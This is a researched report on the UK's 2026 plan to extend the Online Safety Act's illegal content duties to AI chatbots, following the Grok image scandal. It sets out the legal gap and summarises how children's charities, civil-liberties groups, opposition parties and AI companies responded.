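# How AI companies, children's charities, civil-liberties groups and opposition parties responded to the UK's 2026 plan to regulate AI chatbots

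## What the government announced in February 2026 and the legal gap behind it

On 15 and 16 February 2026 the UK government announced that it would require all AI chatbot providers to meet the illegal content duties of the Online Safety Act 2023. AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, are programs that answer users in conversation, usually by running a large language model. The Act requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children, and Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces it. Ministers also promised to consult on restricting children's use of chatbots and on several social media measures. Chatbot companies, children's charities, digital-rights groups and opposition politicians responded over the following months.

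The dispute is partly about how the Online Safety Act was drafted. Parliament passed it in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, but designed it mainly for social media and search engines. The Act covered some chatbots because of particular features but left out others that posed much the same risks.

### How the Act decides what it covers

The Act has no category for chatbots. It applies to services according to what people can do on them, and Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three kinds. User-to-user services let people encounter content that other users have posted or shared, as on social media. Search services let people search more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornographic images, video or audio.

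*The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), written for the House of Commons Library, summarises two sets of duties on user-to-user and search services. The illegal content duties, in force since March 2025, require providers to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take steps to reduce it. If children are likely to use a service, the children's safety duties, in force since July 2025, also require the provider to protect under-18s from content that is legal but harmful to them, such as material promoting eating disorders. Pornography services have a narrower duty to use "highly effective" age assurance, which checks or estimates a user's age, for example with an identity document or a face scan. The February commitment on chatbots covered only the illegal content duties.

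Ofcom had explained in November 2024 how a chatbot could fall into these categories. By then, an American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character, and users of a chatbot platform had built "virtual clones" of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explained that a chatbot service is user-to-user if several people can talk to the bot in a group chat or can share its output with each other. A service is also user-to-user if users can build their own chatbots and offer them to others. A chatbot that fetches live results from several websites is a search service, and one that can generate pornography has to check users' ages.

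A chatbot with none of these features is outside the Act altogether. The usual name for the type at issue is a standalone chatbot: one that generates its own answers, does not search the live internet and does not let users share content with each other. As DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges, two chatbots that pose a similar risk can therefore come with different protections. (DCMS is the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which by then had charge of online safety.)

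Even if the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover all of the chatbot's answers. The duties on illegal content and children's safety apply only to content that users share with each other or encounter through search. If someone asks a search-enabled chatbot for a story and it writes one without searching, the story is generally not regulated, even though the service is.

Cody Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, thinks the gap is wider than Ofcom's 2024 letter implied. Ofcom had written that anything a user-made chatbot produces counts as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, points out that the Act requires content that another user may encounter, and a private conversation with a chatbot probably doesn't meet that requirement. Search raises a similar difficulty because the Act refers to results presented in response to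 a request "made by the user", and a chatbot often does the searching on the user's behalf. The risk assessment duties cover how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, which makes more sense for a social network than for a conversation between one person and a chatbot.

For that reason Rei-Anderson objects to the word "loophole", which ministers used throughout. Rei-Anderson reads the Act as a law to limit the spread of bad content, so adding chatbots to the list of regulated services would do little without also rewriting the duties. Rewriting them has drawbacks too. A duty to monitor individual conversations could compromise privacy, and a site that hosts downloadable models could hardly assess each one for possible illegality. This is one lawyer's interpretation, but Ofcom came closer to this view in February 2026, when it stated that one-to-one chatbot content involving no search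 or sharing falls outside the main duties.

### Grok, X and xAI

Ofcom made that statement because of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can publicly ask Grok for text and images through its account on the social network X. They can also use it through a separate service, which Ofcom calls the standalone Grok service.

In early January 2026 reports spread that people were using the Grok account on X to create and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. On 12 January Ofcom announced that it had contacted X on 5 January, set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation, received one, and opened a formal investigation. On 15 January X said it had put measures in place to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people.

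Ofcom could act against X because X is a user-to-user service, where other users could see the images. The Act treats AI-generated content shared on such a service the same way as human-made content. X therefore had to assess the risk of illegal images appearing, take proportionate steps to prevent them, and remove them swiftly once it knew of them.

None of these duties applies if someone generates the same image in a private session on the standalone Grok service, Grok makes it without searching the internet, and no other user sees it. In its update of 3 February 2026, Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. However, because Grok could produce pornography, Ofcom was still examining whether to investigate xAI over the age checks meant to stop children reaching it.

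The images themselves were illegal, but the online safety regulator had no power to hold the chatbot's provider to account for what the chatbot generated. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime however someone made them, and so is sharing an intimate image of a person without consent. Creating or requesting such an image of an adult also became an offence on 6 February 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). These laws apply to individuals. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February.

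The X case has moved slowly even with the law on Ofcom's side. Ofcom found that users who hadn't completed an age check could in some circumstances see pornography on X, and the company fixed the fault (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). In October, nine months into the case, Ofcom set aside the part about children, without making findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional decision.

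### The announcement, item by item

The government published its plan on 15 February, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, presented it the next day. "Technology moves on so quickly that the legislation struggles to keep up," he said, as quoted in DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026). The UK government's press release *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026) contains both firm commitments and subjects for consultation, and news coverage often did not distinguish between them.

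| Measure | What the government said in February | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content duties for all chatbot providers | Commitment | Crime and Policing Bill |
| Preserving a child's data after the child's death | Commitment, with an amendment to follow | Crime and Policing Bill |
| Power to act on the consultation within months | Commitment | Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill |
| Restrictions on children's use of chatbots | Consultation | Would use the new power |
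| Minimum age for social media | Consultation | Would use the new power |
| Limits on features such as infinite scrolling | Consultation | Would use the new power |
| Age limits or other curbs on children's VPN use | Consultation, where VPNs undermine safety protections | Would use the new power |
| Change to the digital age of consent | Consultation | Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill |
| Stopping children sending or receiving nude images | Consultation on how companies could best do it | None specified |

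A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's location and traffic, so people can use one to avoid national age checks. The digital age of consent is the age at which a child can agree to a company processing their personal data. It was 13, according to *Proposals to ban social media for children* (Woodhouse, 2026), published shortly before the announcement.

The government said it would "force all AI chatbot providers" to obey the illegal content duties. Its notes for journalists described an amendment that would give ministers the power to require this of chatbots then outside the Act. Chatbot companies would face no new duty until ministers used that power.

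Reuters' *UK eyes rapid ban on social media for under 16s* (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, was also concerned that some children were forming one-to-one relationships with AI systems that nobody had designed with child safety in mind. This concern is about companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. The government's firm commitment did not address it, because a child can become dependent on a chatbot without ever seeing anything illegal. Any remedy for that dependence would have to come from the consultation.

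### Two bills and two powers

The government split its plan between two bills already before Parliament. The ministers handling the Crime and Policing Bill told peers that the Online Safety Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI services (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). To fix this, they proposed a new clause, which the law firm CMS (2026) identifies as amendment 429A. The clause became section 216A of the Act.

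The section 216A power lets ministers make regulations extending the Online Safety Act to AI services that can produce illegal content. It is a Henry VIII power, meaning that ministers can use it to change an Act of Parliament without passing a new one. The amendment, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*, covered any provision of the Act "in relation to illegal AI-generated content". According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, ministers may use the version Parliament enacted only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate the Act's priority offences, which include terrorism and child sexual abuse. Within those limits, the power applies to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, not only chatbots.

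The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* gives ministers power over children's access through a new section 214A of the Online Safety Act. They can require providers to prevent or restrict access by children up to a specified age, either to a whole internet service or to particular features. For example, they could cap children's daily time on a service or restrict features that let strangers contact them. The section does not mention chatbots, but "internet services" is wide enough to include them. Ministers had to report progress to Parliament within three months of the Act's passing, with a timetable for laying the first draft regulations within twelve months of that report. A separate section lets them set the digital age of consent anywhere from 13 to 16.

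The chatbot power can protect users of any age, but only from illegal content, while the access power can protect only children, but from any risk of harm, including from legal content. Many of the reactions concern only one of these powers. A charity calling for an under-16 social media ban was talking about the second bill, so its statement is poor evidence of its views on chatbots. A group could also support illegal content duties for chatbot companies but oppose the age checks that an access restriction would bring.

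### Penalties and dates

Ofcom can fine a company that breaks its duties up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it in the UK. The court can make an order only if it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. Ofcom has said it is unlikely to seek blocking routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. By January 2026, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms under the Act and issued six fines.

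Standalone chatbots will face these penalties for illegal content only after ministers make regulations under section 216A. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported in December that the government had decided to close the gap and was consulting on how to do it.

The dates below for the parliamentary stages come from the law firms DLA Piper (2026), Osborne Clarke (2026) and RPC (*Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, 2026). The September entries come from Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) and DCMS's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026).

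- **12 January 2026:** Ofcom opens its investigation into X.
- **19 January:** The government announces a consultation on children's social media use.
- **21 January:** The House of Lords defeats the government and votes for a social media ban for under-16s.
- **3 February:** Ofcom says it cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.
- **15–16 February:** The government announces its plan for chatbots.
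- **2 March:** The consultation opens under the title "Growing up in the online world".
- **9 March:** The Commons rejects the Lords' amendments on social media and VPNs in favour of a general power.
- **18 March:** The Lords approve the Kidron amendments, Baroness Kidron's proposals to make supplying an unsafe or unassessed chatbot a crime.
- **29 April:** Both bills become law, with the chatbot power and the access power in them.
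- **26 May:** The consultation on children's lives online closes.
- **8 September:** Lisa Nandy, the Secretary of State at DCMS, tells the Commons the government's next steps on protecting children online.
- **9 September:** The government says it will legislate to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images.
- **14 October:** Ofcom narrows its X investigation to illegal content.
- **8 December:** The government opens a consultation on using the chatbot power, to close on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow that year.

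## What charities, rights groups and opposition parties said in the first days

Charities, rights groups and opposition parties began responding on the evening of 15 February 2026, before Starmer presented the plan in person. Several children's organisations welcomed the promise to make every chatbot provider meet the illegal content duties. Open Rights Group, Big Brother Watch, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats complained about age checks, limits on VPNs, new powers for ministers and the lack of a decision on keeping under-16s off social media, but did not object to the chatbot promise in their statements.

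Most statements were only a few sentences long, and most speakers responded to the part of the plan that covered an issue they already campaigned on. A group that did not mention chatbots may have agreed with the duties, doubted them or had other priorities that day.

### The two charities in the government's press release

The UK government quoted two charities in its press release, the NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation. The NSPCC is a children's charity that runs the Childline helpline. The Molly Rose Foundation is a suicide prevention charity set up by the father of Molly Russell, who killed herself at 14 after viewing harmful content online. Both charities publicly supported the plan and asked the government to do more. The government chose whom to quote and included no critics, so the release is poor evidence of what charities in general thought.

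Chris Sherwood, the NSPCC's chief executive, said much of the plan matched what the charity had been pressing for. He wanted companies to enforce their age limits and stop using addictive design, and he wanted platforms, device makers and AI companies to do more to block harmful content before children see it. He said that if the government acted quickly, these measures "would offer far better protection than a blanket ban" on social media for under-16s.

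The NSPCC's *Government must stand up to big tech*, published shortly before the consultation opened, had set out the same three demands in more detail. The charity wanted the existing minimum age of 13 on social media enforced, which Sherwood said would protect 2.5 million children without any new law. For AI tools, it wanted the law to make companies use technology that stops people creating, sharing or viewing illegal images. This demand is the closest of the three to the chatbot duties, though the duties cover much more than images.

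Sherwood preferred these measures to a ban, but said a ban "would be better than nothing" if the government failed to deliver them. In February, both the ban and limits on addictive features were still only subjects for consultation.

He said in the Guardian's *Makers of AI Chatbots That Put Children at Risk Face Big Fines* (2026) that young people were contacting the charity's helpline about harm from chatbots, and that he did not trust technology companies to design them safely. He described a 14-year-old girl who had talked to a chatbot about her eating habits and body dysmorphia and received inaccurate information. He said social media had brought young people large benefits but also a lot of harm, and that "AI is going to be that on steroids if we're not careful".

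Inaccurate advice about eating is probably legal, so the illegal content duties would do little in a case like this. The children's safety duties might do more, but the February commitment left them out. Sherwood's concerns therefore went beyond what the plan would fix, though this isn't apparent from his few lines in the press release.

Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, "strongly" welcomed the government's ambition. He expected safety improvements within months, including action against high-risk chatbots and measures to stop girls being coerced into sending nude photos. That was optimistic for chatbots, since ministers were still consulting in December on how to use their new power. Burrows called the plan "a welcome downpayment" and asked Starmer to commit to a new Online Safety Act.

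His reasons are in the Molly Rose Foundation's *A roadmap for a better online future* (2026), published the same month. The charity wanted a general duty of care, which would make companies deal with any harm they could reasonably foresee, and a requirement to test products before release. It gave X's launch of "nudification" tools on Grok as an example of what happens without one. On chatbots it asked for several further things:

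- The government should state clearly that the Act covers chatbots. By the charity's account, Ofcom had suggested in discussions that it wanted to keep some "tactical ambiguity" on the point.
- Companies should not offer under-16s chatbots with human personas until they can show that these meet high standards of safety and wellbeing.
- Chatbots with human personas should count as Category 1 services, the group with the most extensive duties under the Act. Ofcom had so far used size to decide which services belong in it, and the charity wanted it to consider risk as well.
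- The law should ensure that a chatbot's answers can trigger the illegal content duties at all.

The last request concerns a possible flaw in the government's main commitment. Under the Act, a provider judging whether content is illegal must consider the mental element of the offence, such as intent. The Molly Rose Foundation wrote that people presume a chatbot cannot meet this test. Words that would be illegal if a person wrote them could then be legal if a chatbot generated them, so extending the duties to all chatbots would achieve less than it appeared to. This is a campaign group's reading of the law. Ministers could probably settle the question in regulations, because the section 216A power specifically covers illegal AI-generated content.

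The foundation also opposed an Australian-style social media ban. It argued that harm would move to services outside the ban, which in Australia include Discord, Roblox and AI chatbots, and that teenagers would face a "cliff edge" at 16, when they gained access to poorly regulated platforms. According to Reuters, Kendall said some child-protection groups had the same two concerns. The foundation instead wanted age limits that worked like film ratings, with a higher minimum age for services that offer riskier features, including livestreaming and chatbots with human personas.

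Shortened versions of the two statements also appeared elsewhere, including in the Christian charity CARE's *Government to close illegal content AI loopholes* (2026). CARE kept Sherwood's comparison with a blanket ban but left out his warning that pressure for a ban would grow unless there was real change.

### Other children's organisations

5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, published its response, *UK Government takes aim at manipulative digital design practices*, the same week. In it, Colette Collins-Walsh, the foundation's head of UK affairs, said that chatbots were already causing serious harm to young people and that it was "reassuring to see this loophole being closed". The foundation's honorary president, Baroness Kidron, took her own chatbot amendments to the House of Lords the following month.

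5Rights welcomed the illegal content duties for chatbot providers but did not think closing the loophole was enough. It wrote that protections "must go further" and deal with harms to children more broadly. Collins-Walsh said that harmful design, as well as harmful content, causes much of the danger children face online. This was the most direct criticism of the chatbot commitment from any children's group that week. 5Rights also asked the government to remove anything that stopped regulators acting against companies that ignore their responsibilities.

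SWGfL, an online safety charity that works with schools, took a similar position on 16 February. In *No platform gets a free pass*, Charlotte Aynsley, its head of online safety policy, welcomed the measures. She said that AI-generated content, including material from chatbots, had already caused harm, and mentioned synthetic sexual imagery and child sexual abuse material. The illegal content duties address both kinds of content. The charity cautioned against a blanket social media ban, which it said could create an illusion of safety while leaving unsafe design and addictive algorithms in place.

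On about 17 February, Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, said she was pleased that the prime minister had listened to her concerns and was working to close legal loopholes, citing chatbots, VPNs that undermine safety protections, and infinite scrolling. Of these, the government had made a firm commitment only on chatbots. In what appears to be an earlier statement, she said she would support a social media ban if ministers consulted first and then produced a clear plan to enforce it.

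Mark Rowland, chief executive of the Mental Health Foundation, spoke only about social media. In the foundation's *We respond to government announcements on online safety and protections for children*, which appears to answer the same announcement, he criticised endless scrolling and algorithms that keep children "glued to content". He said the Online Safety Act already gave the government the power to make many of the changes needed. Burrows wanted a new Act, so even charities that welcomed the plan disagreed somewhat about whether the problem was the law or how the authorities used it.

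Ellen Roome, whose son Jools Sweeney died in 2022 aged 14, had campaigned for a law to preserve a child's online data after death. The Guardian's *What Social Media Restrictions Has Keir Starmer Announced?* (2026) reported that the plan would require companies to preserve the data within five days of a death being reported, so that a coroner or Ofcom could see it. Roome welcomed the change but told Sky News, in a report carried in Coast FM's *'No platform gets a free pass,' says PM* (2026), that more had to be done to stop children being harmed in the first place.

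The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed, did not appear in the government's press release or in the Guardian's and Sky's reports, but it had raised concerns about chatbots before the plan. Hardy (2025) reported in *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* that the foundation's analysts had found criminal material on a platform where users could simulate sexual scenarios with child characters, some depicted as young as seven. The foundation called for urgent safeguards at the time.

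### Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch

Open Rights Group campaigns on privacy and free expression online. Its response, *Online harms*, begins by listing the government's proposals, including one to make chatbot providers meet duties on illegal content. The group did not object to that proposal, but James Baker, who runs its programme on large technology companies, criticised the government for "abandoning comprehensive AI regulation" under pressure from those companies. He called the plan "whack-a-mole" because it dealt with individual harms and product features and did not address the power of the dominant companies.

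Open Rights Group did object to age restrictions on chatbots, on which the government was only consulting. Companies can't exclude children without checking users' ages, so the group expected millions more people to hand over face scans or identity documents to use chatbots, VPNs and social media. It had written to Kendall asking for compulsory privacy and security standards for the companies that carry out age checks. More than 600 members of the public signed the letter, and so did the Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for those companies.

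Baker also complained that "Government has not spoken to civil liberties groups about these proposals." He was concerned that ministers were giving themselves and their successors powers to introduce controversial policies without full parliamentary scrutiny. Open Rights Group was referring to the Henry VIII power it expected in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, which ministers could use to introduce a social media ban. The chatbot power in the Crime and Policing Bill is also a Henry VIII power, but the group did not criticise it in this statement.

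The government had said in its press release that ministers were "already engaging with parents, young people and civil society groups". That is compatible with Baker's account, since ministers could have met children's charities without meeting civil-liberties groups. Baker's complaint was strongest on the parts of the plan that were already decided. From 2 March, anyone could respond to the consultation on restricting children's use of chatbots, but by then ministers had decided on the illegal content duties and on taking the new powers.

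Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against state surveillance, responded on 16 February and addressed only VPNs. In its *Response to government plans to limit children's access to VPNs* (2026), legal and policy officer Maya Thomas called restricting under-16s' access "a draconian crackdown on the civil liberties of children and adults alike". Her main argument was that VPN providers could enforce this effectively only by checking the age of every user, including adults.

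Thomas said the prime minister had announced that the government "intends to restrict" VPN access for under-16s. This made the proposal sound more settled than it was, because the government had promised only to consult on limits and its press release did not specify an age. De Souza, who welcomed VPN limits, had also spoken of them as something the government was already doing. Thomas's statement clearly shows her group's view on VPNs, but not its view on the chatbot duties.

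### The opposition parties

Laura Trott, the Conservative shadow education secretary, attacked the government for delay. She told the Guardian that its claim to be taking "immediate action" was not credible when the consultation had not yet begun. She called the announcement "more smoke and mirrors" and said Labour had no view on whether under-16s should be able to use social media. She said she was "clear that we should stop under-16s accessing these platforms", but none of her reported remarks was about chatbots.

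Lord Nash, a Conservative former minister, was leading the campaign for a ban in the House of Lords, which had voted for one on 21 January. Elliott reported in *No platform gets 'free pass' as Starmer unveils online child safety crackdown* that Nash welcomed the measure on preserving children's data but called the consultation "delay dressed up as process". He wanted MPs to accept the Lords' amendment when it returned to the Commons. Becky Foljambe, the founder of Health Professionals for Safer Screens, told ministers to "stop talking and act", according to the Sky report on Coast FM's site.

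The Liberal Democrats prepared a statement, *Online child safety consultation* (2026), for release at 10.30pm on 15 February. In it, Munira Wilson, their spokesperson for education, children and families, said that the government "continues to kick the can down the road" and asked for a firm timetable. She too was responding to the consultation and the new powers, and did not mention chatbots. Her party wanted film-style age ratings that would keep under-16s off harmful social media without blocking educational guides or family chats.

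Wilson also said that Parliament deserved "a real say" and that Starmer's approach would limit oversight "now and in the future", a complaint Trott did not make in her reported remarks. The government had promised votes on whatever it decided after the consultation, but the Guardian reported on 16 February that Downing Street could not say whether MPs and peers would get a full debate and the chance to amend the measures. Wilson was therefore asking for both faster action and closer scrutiny, which are hard to combine because the government wanted the power so that it would not have to pass another Act.

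The press release and the reports by the Guardian, LBC and Sky did not quote Reform UK, the Greens or the SNP, so these sources do not show what view, if any, the three parties had of the chatbot duties.

### How far the groups opposed each other

The table compares positions on each measure. It includes views on a social media ban that some groups had published separately from their responses to the plan.

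| Group and speaker | Date in February | Illegal content duties for chatbots | Social media ban for under-16s | Other parts of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPCC, Chris Sherwood | 15 | Welcomed stronger action on AI tools | Preferred other measures | Wanted an end to addictive design |
| Molly Rose Foundation, Andy Burrows | 15 | Welcomed action on high-risk chatbots | Opposed | Welcomed action on nude images |
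| 5Rights Foundation, Colette Collins-Walsh | Same week | Welcomed, but wanted wider protection | Wanted action beyond bans | Welcomed action on design and data preservation |
| SWGfL, Charlotte Aynsley | 16 | Welcomed | Cautioned against | Wanted a stronger Act |
| Children's Commissioner, Rachel de Souza | About 17 | Welcomed action on chatbots | Would support if enforceable | Welcomed limits on VPNs and scrolling |
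| Mental Health Foundation, Mark Rowland | Undated | Not mentioned | No position stated | Criticised addictive design |
| Open Rights Group, James Baker | Undated | Listed without objection | Objected to the age checks it would need | Objected to ministers' powers |
| Big Brother Watch, Maya Thomas | 16 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Opposed VPN limits |
| Conservatives, Laura Trott | 15 | Not mentioned | Demanded | Criticised delay |
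| Liberal Democrats, Munira Wilson | 15 | Not mentioned | Wanted age ratings to exclude under-16s from harmful platforms | Criticised delay and limited scrutiny |

The children's charities supported the chatbot duties on illegal content, and neither civil-liberties group opposed them: Open Rights Group did not object, and Big Brother Watch was addressing a different issue.

Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, raised the clearest doubt about the duties themselves. He thought that bringing chatbots into the Act would probably require tailored rules, and that these would complicate a law he already considered too prescriptive, as reported in the firm's *'Tailored rules' for AI chatbots 'would add to Online Safety Act complexity'*. Rei-Anderson made a related objection, that duties written for social networks do not suit private conversations with a chatbot. Neither argued that chatbot companies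 should be free to generate illegal content.

The Molly Rose Foundation shared some of Fava's criticism of the Act but wanted much stricter regulation. It blamed detailed rules for making Ofcom's codes of practice unambitious, and wanted Parliament to set broad duties and judge companies by results.

Child-safety campaigners disagreed about a social media ban. Trott, Nash and Foljambe wanted ministers to act at once, while the NSPCC, the Molly Rose Foundation and SWGfL thought a blanket ban was the wrong remedy. Open Rights Group objected to the ban on privacy grounds. The Molly Rose Foundation and the Liberal Democrats both proposed ratings like those for films, but the Liberal Democrats' Wilson presented them as a way to ban harmful platforms for under-16s, and the foundation as an alternative to a ban.

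De Souza welcomed the limits on VPNs that Thomas called draconian. Age checks were likely to cause disagreement too. The NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation wanted companies to enforce their age limits properly, but stricter enforcement usually means collecting more information about users, which worried Open Rights Group. The group had asked for privacy standards, which left some room for compromise, at least on how companies carry out the checks.

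The charities and the rights group also differed over speed. Sherwood and Burrows praised the government for promising to act within months. Baker and Wilson objected to the powers that would allow this because ministers could use them with less scrutiny from Parliament. None of the four said in these statements how much scrutiny they would give up for faster protection, or how long children should wait for a full Act.

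## What chatbot companies said and what they changed

techUK, the technology industry's main UK trade body, said in *Children Online* (2026), published on 14 May, that it was "in principle, reasonable" to extend Online Safety Act duties to chatbots the Act doesn't cover, but asked ministers to keep any new AI rules narrow. The chatbot companies' own positions are harder to establish. Google, Meta and Microsoft gave a parliamentary committee their views on AI regulation in general, and eight companies with chatbots responded to the government's consultation on children's lives online, but none of this shows whether a particular company accepted the illegal content duties.

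### Google's evidence before the plan

Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 21 January 2026, more than three weeks before the government announced its plan. The committee's transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), has the wrong year in its heading.

Walden thought the UK was right to regulate AI according to its context and to leave much of the work to the existing regulator in each field. She said governments should check that existing law leaves a gap before they pass any new law, because "anything that is illegal without AI is also illegal with AI".

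That is true of a person who makes or shares an illegal image, but the Act put no matching duty on providers of standalone chatbots. The gap Ofcom described two weeks later in the Grok case therefore seems to meet Walden's test. Nobody on the committee asked her about standalone chatbots, so the transcript does not include Google's view on the gap.

Walden was more cautious about liability. She said it seemed unreasonable to hold the developer, or even the company that deployed the model, responsible if someone gets around a chatbot's safeguards and circulates the result. Baroness Kennedy asked why the companies that make the profits should not be responsible. Walden replied that responsibility should depend on the harm and on each party's role in it.

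The MP Afzal Khan asked when AI products should have age restrictions, and at what age. Walden described parental controls, privacy protections and lessons in using AI, but did not name an age. She said restrictions should let children learn and explore, because children also have rights to privacy and free expression.

### Meta and Microsoft nine days after the plan

Rob Sherman of Meta and Ginny Badanes of Microsoft appeared before the same committee on 25 February, nine days after Starmer presented the chatbot plan. But the transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), contains no discussion of the plan, so their answers are evidence of what the two companies wanted from regulation, not of how they responded to the plan.

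Badanes opposed a single age limit for all AI tools and wanted stronger safeguards where the risk to children is higher. She said a chatbot that children form relationships with is riskier than a tutoring app, though the app may need some restrictions too. She supported "clear and proportionate regulation" and said responsibility should follow "meaningful control", so that a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the platform that carries its output each answer for what they can influence.

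Sherman wanted the phone's operating system to check a user's age once, instead of every app checking it separately. Each app would then receive only the user's age or age range, such as 16 or over 18. Parents would not have to hand over documents or card details repeatedly. The change would also move much of the work from Meta to Apple and Google, which run the two main phone systems.

Baroness Chakrabarti asked who should be liable if a chatbot gives bad legal advice or manipulates someone who came to it for emotional support. Sherman would not say what the legal framework should be. He said several parties would usually be involved, and a court would have to consider which was best placed to prevent the harm.

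### What techUK asked for

techUK represents more than 1,100 technology companies, according to techUK's *Blanket social media bans will push children to less moderated platforms* (2026), a press release issued the same day as its policy paper. It speaks for its members collectively, so its position does not prove what any one of them thought.

The paper accepts that children can become emotionally dependent on chatbots, especially those designed to feel like relationships. techUK proposed three questions for deciding which services should face new obligations:

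- Does the service encourage strong emotional attachment?
- Does it personalise its answers in ways that deepen dependence?
- Do children use it in a setting where they are already vulnerable?

techUK wanted new AI obligations to cover only companion services and to exempt AI features built into other products. Its main example was an AI tutor on a school platform, which it thought heavy regulation could damage without making children safer. It praised the Department for Education's standards for such tools, which rule out manipulative design and human-like personas.

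The proposed exemption is difficult to reconcile with the rest of the paper. techUK argued that regulation of online services in general should depend on what a service does and whether children use it, regardless of label, brand or size, yet it wanted to exempt embedded AI features as a class. An assistant inside a messaging app might remember what a child confides and respond with affection, but still count as an embedded feature. Some respondents to the government's consultation warned that chatbots inside popular messaging services bring new risks to places children already use.

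It is also unclear how techUK's limit fits with its support for extending the Act. The group's three questions are about dependence, but the government's firm commitment was about illegal content. If the limit also applied to the illegal content duties, they might not cover a general-purpose chatbot that could generate child abuse images, because it was not designed as a companion.

### What the companies told the consultation

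In its spring consultation on children's lives online, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked about age limits for chatbots and restrictions on risky features. It did not ask about the illegal content duties, so a company's response might not mention them.

DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026) lists the organisations that responded but does not attribute views on chatbots to named companies. The table combines that list with the evidence that Google, Meta and Microsoft gave to Parliament.

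| Company | Chatbot | On DSIT's list | Main view given to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok | Yes | – |
| X | Grok account on X | Yes | – |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Yes | – |
| Google | Gemini | Yes | Verify a gap before passing new laws |
| Meta | Meta AI | Yes | Check ages once, at operating-system level |
| Microsoft | Copilot | Yes | Stronger safeguards for riskier uses |
| Anthropic | Claude | Yes | – |
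| Snap | My AI | Yes | – |
| Character.AI | Characters, many of them made by users | No | – |
| Replika | Companion chatbot | No | – |

A dash means only that the company's view does not appear in either hearing. Searches found no public comment by OpenAI on the plan and no published copy of its consultation response. Character.AI and Replika may have expressed views elsewhere, so their absence from the list is not evidence of support or opposition.

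DSIT does describe what "industry" respondents said as a group. They said chatbots could help children with learning, creativity and play. They also acknowledged emotional and psychological risks from features that mimic empathy, friendship or romance, and, together with civil society groups, argued that regulation should concentrate on features such as these:

- simulated emotions
- memory that persists from one conversation to the next
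- romantic or sexual roleplay
- techniques that keep users talking

Companies also supported limiting how chatbots discuss sensitive subjects and reminding users that they are talking to an AI. DSIT attributes the calls for minimum ages to "non-industry" respondents. This suggests companies preferred limits on features to limits on access, though an individual company may have told DSIT otherwise.

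The industry group includes games companies and other businesses that make no chatbots, and DSIT's summary sometimes includes a point that only one respondent made. The summary is therefore better evidence of which arguments businesses used than of how many businesses supported each one.

Even so, the industry responses, Badanes's evidence and techUK's paper all single out chatbots that imitate relationships. A rule limited to companion products would mainly affect companies such as Character.AI and Replika. A rule based on features such as persistent memory and a friendly manner would reach further, because general-purpose assistants can have them too.

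The list of respondents includes VodafoneThree, a mobile network operator, but does not show whether it backed restrictions on chatbots. VodafoneThree sells phones and connections to families, so it benefits if parents believe that phones are safe for children, and most of the cost of chatbot duties would fall on other companies. Age-check companies such as Yoti, which also responded, have a more direct interest because age limits on chatbots would bring them customers.

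### Changes to products

Several companies had restricted what their chatbots would do, or who could use them, before the government announced its plan.

| Date | Company | Change | Who it affected | Before or after the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls in ChatGPT | Teenagers whose accounts a parent had linked | Before |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No more open-ended chats with characters | Under-18s | Before |
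| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction, with extra safeguards for likely minors | ChatGPT users | Before |
| January 2026 | X | Measures to stop the Grok account creating intimate images of people | Users of the Grok account on X | Before |
| Planned by 25 February 2026 | Google | Parental approval before a child can turn off supervision | Children with supervised accounts | Unclear |

The first four changes cannot have been responses to the February plan. X acted after public outrage and after Ofcom opened its investigation, and its decision may have influenced the government. In *UK: Govt plans to extend online safety rules to AI chatbots*, Booth (2026) described ministers as "emboldened" by X's change when they prepared the crackdown.

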